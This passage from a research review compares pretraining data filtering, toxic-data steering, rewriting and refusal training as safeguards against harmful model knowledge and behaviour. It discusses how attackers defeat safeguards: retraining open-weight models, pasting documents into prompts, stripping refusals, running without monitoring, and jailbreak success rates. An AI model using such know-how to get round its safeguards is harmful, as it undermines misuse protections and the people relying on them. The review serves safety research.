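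This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The $200,000 also paid for exam questions and for subjects other than biology, neither of which an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how well it works. A small, careless collection might be almost as good as an expert one, or it might be useless. Retraining filtered models on collections of different size and quality would show how much the effort matters, and the experiment could use a harmless subject such as medicine.

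The cost may also fall on only one person, since anyone who retrains an open-weight model can publish the result for others to download for free. Retraining cost is a better defence against a lone amateur than against a group with some money or a community that shares its work.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned in training, such as a paper that a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool finds. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers on the target subjects. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

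Circuit breaking made filtered models less likely to give the right answer when the abstract in the prompt contained it, presumably because the method disrupts the processing of the subject as well as the recall of it. It may also have made retraining slightly less effective. But no combination of safeguards withstood retraining followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. Anyone who downloads a model can do both, so circuit breaking doesn't fully protect open-weight models.

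The test is easy, however, because finding an answer in an abstract takes little more than reading ability. Making a weapon would involve combining many papers, noticing what they leave out and working out why a procedure failed. A model without background knowledge might do much worse at that, even with access to every paper, but the experiment did not test this. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right documents for the model could also read them without its help. That is a fair point about a single abstract, but less so about a large technical literature that a non-expert would struggle to understand.

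A filtered model's ability to use supplied documents is useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted scientists and disconnect the database for everyone else.

### Disagreement over the value of filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, says the company decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons partly because models can use outside information. He expects this problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools. He also says removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect. Removing more had mixed results, and making a model truly unhelpful with weapons would probably have meant cutting so much biology and chemistry that it became far less useful to scientists.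 Wei prefers classifiers that monitor conversations, because a developer can update them when a new jailbreak appears.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, passed on this explanation in an online discussion, and O'Brien replied, speaking for himself. He welcomed the account but thought it too vague to settle the matter, because it left out how much harmless knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, how good the filters were, and what replaced the removed text. His team had found that extra general biology text made up for most of the damage. He also asked whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

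Wei's report of a small effect fits the published result at a threshold of 0.939, where filtering lowered the WMDP score by 2.9 points. The Deep Ignorance models lost much more of the target knowledge, with little sign of harm to general ability. But those models were small and their tests covered textbook knowledge, so the results can't show that a filter would make a far more capable model with search tools unhelpful to a weapons maker.

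A more general argument against filtering is that a model with a search tool could look up the removed information even if the filter were perfect. To stop the model from using that information, a developer would need to monitor its use or train it to refuse, and if these safeguards worked reliably, the filter would add little. The argument is strong for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, provided the safeguards are reliable. It fails for open-weight models, as O'Brien pointed out, because users can remove refusals and run the model without monitoring.

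O'Brien also proposed a way to reduce the harm filtering does to science. A developer could pretrain one filtered model and give it to nearly all users, then train a copy on the removed text for biologists and others who register. Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal and expect the additional training to be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. The developer's main advantage is that it already has the removed text. A method like DETER might weaken that advantage, since whatever slows an attacker's retraining would probably slow the developer's too.

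## Teaching filtered models to refuse and to recognise harm

A developer who filters a subject out of pretraining will usually still want the finished model to decline requests about it. A user can paste the missing information into the prompt, and a model without the facts may invent an answer, as one medical model did when it attributed botulism to peer pressure. The usual remedy is refusal training, which fine-tunes a model on requests paired with polite refusals. This may work badly on a filtered model, because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can decline it, and it may need to have seen harmful text to do that. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters weaken a model's recognition of toxic text, which gives this objection some support, but they did not test refusals. Later experiments that tested refusals produced conflicting results.

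### Adding toxic text and steering away from it

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the opposite of filtering by adding toxic text to clean pretraining data. They trained Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on clean text from C4 mixed with toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The toxic share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different seeds on each mixture, which few of the threshold sweeps did.

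Li and colleagues then tried to make each finished model less toxic, mainly by activation steering. This method finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifts the activations away from toxicity while the model writes. They steered 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, at three strengths. They also tried prompting the model for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

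The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Perspective scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, whose prompts concern minority groups. The loss is measured on general web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
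|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

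The model pretrained on data with 10% toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and rose at higher shares, but stayed below that of the steered clean model. With DPO, 10% and 15% gave almost equal results, so the best share is only approximate. Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own.

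Comparing the models at equal steering strength exaggerates the advantage of training on toxic text, because medium and strong steering raised the loss of the model trained on it more. Strong steering raised that model's loss by 0.61, against 0.28 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between the toxic model under medium steering (loss 2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). The toxic model is still far better on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. The results for weak steering and DPO are better evidence, since both left the two models with nearly the same loss.

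Li and colleagues also ran jailbreak attacks with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about equally often on both models (80% and 82%). With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the other. If the requests are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance.

### Why toxic text might make steering easier

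A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap as

entanglement of concept i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where v_i is the direction of concept i, as a vector of length 1. A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that another concept lies along the same line. If toxic text is rare in pretraining, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with that of some common concept, and steering away from toxicity then disturbs that concept as well. More toxic text should give toxicity a direction of its own.

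They tested this idea on a tiny model with four-dimensional activations, which had to represent 12 patterns. Some overlap was unavoidable, because with 12 directions in four dimensions the largest entanglement is at least

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43.

When the model was given more examples of the rarest patterns, their entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the average for the other patterns.

The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each attention head's activations to separate toxic from harmless text. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% toxic text than in the clean model, and more heads reached high accuracy. But higher accuracy doesn't show that toxicity is less entangled with other concepts, since a classifier can detect toxicity along a direction that also carries another concept. The large rise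 in loss under strong steering is also the opposite of what a less entangled direction should produce.

The mechanism also does not explain the peak at 10%. As the toxic share grew past 10%, the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity, but steering became less effective. Perhaps the models' tendency to write toxic text eventually grows faster than the ability to steer them away from it.

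The experiment gives little guidance on where to set a filter's threshold. C4 had already been through ordinary cleaning, and even the smallest addition, 5% 4chan, is probably far more than an unfiltered web crawl contains. A threshold sweep would cover the range between these two levels. The results do show that the model with the least toxic output straight after pretraining may not be the least toxic once training is finished.

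### Removing harmful pages or rewriting them

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering with rewriting in models of 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers each gave every web page a safety score from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted. This catches more unsafe pages but also misjudges more harmless ones.

| Score | Examples of what it covers | Treatment in the full method |
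|---|---|---|
| 0 | Text suitable for everyone, including children | Keep |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | Rewrite |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual medical or financial advice, passing mentions of politics or religion | Rewrite |
| 3 | Prejudiced remarks, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence | Rewrite |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activities | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
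| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

A filter could use any score on this scale as its cut-off. Removing only scores 4 and 5 would take out text that most people would call harmful. Removing everything from 3 up would also remove prejudice and moderate violence, and removing everything from 2 up would also remove a good deal of ordinary political and religious discussion. Maini and colleagues report a filtered model only for the strictest cut-off, so their experiment is not a threshold sweep. That cut-off keeps only text scored 0, which excludes even pages with a mild swear word.

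All the models received the same refusal training and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Such fine-tuning is unrelated to safety, but it often makes models refuse fewer harmful requests. The table shows how many harmful requests the models complied with afterwards, and their average accuracy on nine general tests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with | General tests |
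|---|---|---|
| All scores, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | Not reported |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 5 points compared with no filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. Rewriting unsafe text keeps the topic but changes the presentation. For example, a page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

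Their figures don't support their claim that the moral lessons brought the largest improvement. Compliance fell by 10.2 points when they added rewritten pages to the filtered text, by 8.5 with refusals, and by 5.1 with moral lessons. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing about harm. Refusals in the pretraining text teach the behaviour that the test measures, and might have helped the unfiltered model just as much. Training a model on all the original text plus the same refusals would have settled this.

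The lowest rate, 8.4%, came from a method in which Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random positions in unsafe text during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only in fine-tuning left compliance at about 30%. Labelling during pretraining therefore gave the model a more durable way to tell safe text from unsafe. Chen and colleagues' concern that conditional training still teaches the model the harmful content applies here too.

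Some of the same researchers later tested when to introduce the rewritten pages and refusals (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They trained models of the same size on safe text, adding the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model that never received them was the least safe straight after pretraining, and the models that received them after 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing them after 20% worked best. A long initial period of filtered text therefore did not make models less safe, as long as they were later trained on text about harmful subjects.

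The timing experiment doesn't confirm that filtering is worse than not filtering, because none of its four models trained on the unfiltered text. That claim still depends on the 5-point difference in the earlier paper, which could partly reflect variation between training runs. It also depends on an extremely strict filter, and a model trained without text scored 4 or 5 might have refused as well as the unfiltered model, or better.

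O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one unfiltered and one they describe as trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. On average, the filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered model, and not consistently. They were substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples. Circuit breaking worked on both models. O'Brien and colleagues don't make clear whether the filtered model was also trained on rewritten pages and refusals. If it was, the results apply to the whole method and not to filtering alone.

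### Refusing questions on an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford expected filtering to make refusal training harder, but one of their medical filters made it easier. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence while answering general requests normally. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the refusals on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds.

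The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and answered general requests normally. The document-filtered model learned the task badly, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions. Training the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence gave similar results.

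Their explanation is that the model only has to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Judging toxicity is harder because toxic text consists largely of words that also occur in harmless text, so a model trained on filtered web pages has still trained on most of the words in an insult, only not in that combination. Medical terms such as "catheter" stand out after token removal because they are rare or absent in the model's training data.

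The difference between the two token filters fits this account. Medical words remain fairly familiar after loss masking because they stay in the model's input. The document-filtered model's result is harder to explain. It was trained on medical words in the pages the filter kept, but the unfiltered model was trained on many more and still distinguished health questions from general requests.

Rathi and Radford also trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The classifiers were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. The filtered models could therefore still recognise the removed subject.

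The filtered models had more trouble distinguishing between branches of medicine. When the researchers trained classifiers to separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. One explanation is that both branches are unfamiliar to the filtered models. A developer who had filtered out all of medicine could teach the model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch and answer questions about another.

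For biothreats, this means that what the filter removes affects what the model refuses as well as what it knows. If the filter removes most of virology, questions about weapons and vaccines will both be unfamiliar, so the model can't use unfamiliarity to tell them apart. If the filter removes only the dangerous part, unfamiliarity might roughly distinguish the two, though their shared vocabulary would make the distinction less clear. Refusals that depend on unfamiliar words could also weaken if a user retrained the model on the subject, because the words would become familiar.

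### Is the difference between knowledge and propensity?

A distinction drawn by O'Brien and colleagues would reconcile these results. They separate knowledge, meaning precise facts, from propensities, meaning general tendencies such as a willingness to attempt harmful requests. They speculate that filtering can build lasting safeguards against unwanted knowledge, and that a model needs to have seen bad behaviour only if it is to resist unwanted propensities.

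The biothreat-filtered models resisted retraining for 10,000 steps, while filtering gave the models from *Safety Pretraining* little or no protection. This contrast supports the view that filtering works better against harmful knowledge than against harmful behaviour. The threshold sweeps also support it, since biothreat knowledge soon levelled off as the filter grew stricter and toxic output on C4 did not. A short fine-tuning run can plausibly teach a model the single habit of complying, but not thousands of separate facts.

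But filtering does affect propensities. Toxicity filters reduced toxic output, and Li and colleagues' clean model was the less toxic one until they began to treat it. The distinction is more convincing as a claim about what survives further training than as one about what a filter can change.

The two groups of experiments also measured different outcomes. The biothreat tests checked whether a model knew the right answer, and the compliance tests checked whether it produced harmful text. A model that attempted every dangerous request but always got the facts wrong would look safe in a knowledge test and perhaps unsafe in a compliance test, so the results could differ even if the filters worked equally well.

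The hypothesis also combines what kind of thing the model learns with how widely that thing is spread through the corpus, and these two properties could matter separately.

| | In few documents | In many documents |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Biothreats: cloze scores near chance, long resistance to retraining | Medicine: exam scores near chance, but document filtering resisted retraining only 1.5 times as long as unlearning |
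| Propensity | Not tested in these experiments | Toxicity and compliance: less toxic output, but little or no lasting protection |

The medical results suggest that spread matters even for knowledge. To separate the effect of spread from that of the kind of thing learned, researchers could filter out a rare, harmless habit, such as writing entirely in capital letters, and an equally rare set of facts. If a few fine-tuning examples restored the habit but not the facts, the difference would be due to the kind of thing learned.

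A more direct test would measure knowledge and propensity in the same models. Researchers could pretrain models with a medical filter at several thresholds, give them all the same refusal training, and fine-tune them on mathematics as Maini and colleagues did. They would then count how often each model attempted a health question and how often its answer was correct. Correct answers could become rarer as the filter gets stricter under all three explanations, but the explanations predict different results for attempts.

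| Explanation | Attempts to answer as the filter gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues: a model must see harmful text to learn how to respond to it | More |
| Rathi and Radford: an unfamiliar subject is easy to refuse | Fewer, at least with token removal |
| O'Brien and colleagues: filtering durably removes knowledge but not propensities | Little change, or more |

The experiment would also need a control model trained with an equal amount of text removed at random, to rule out an effect of losing text in general. It would need several seeds per threshold too, because the result that started the dispute was a difference of only 5 points.
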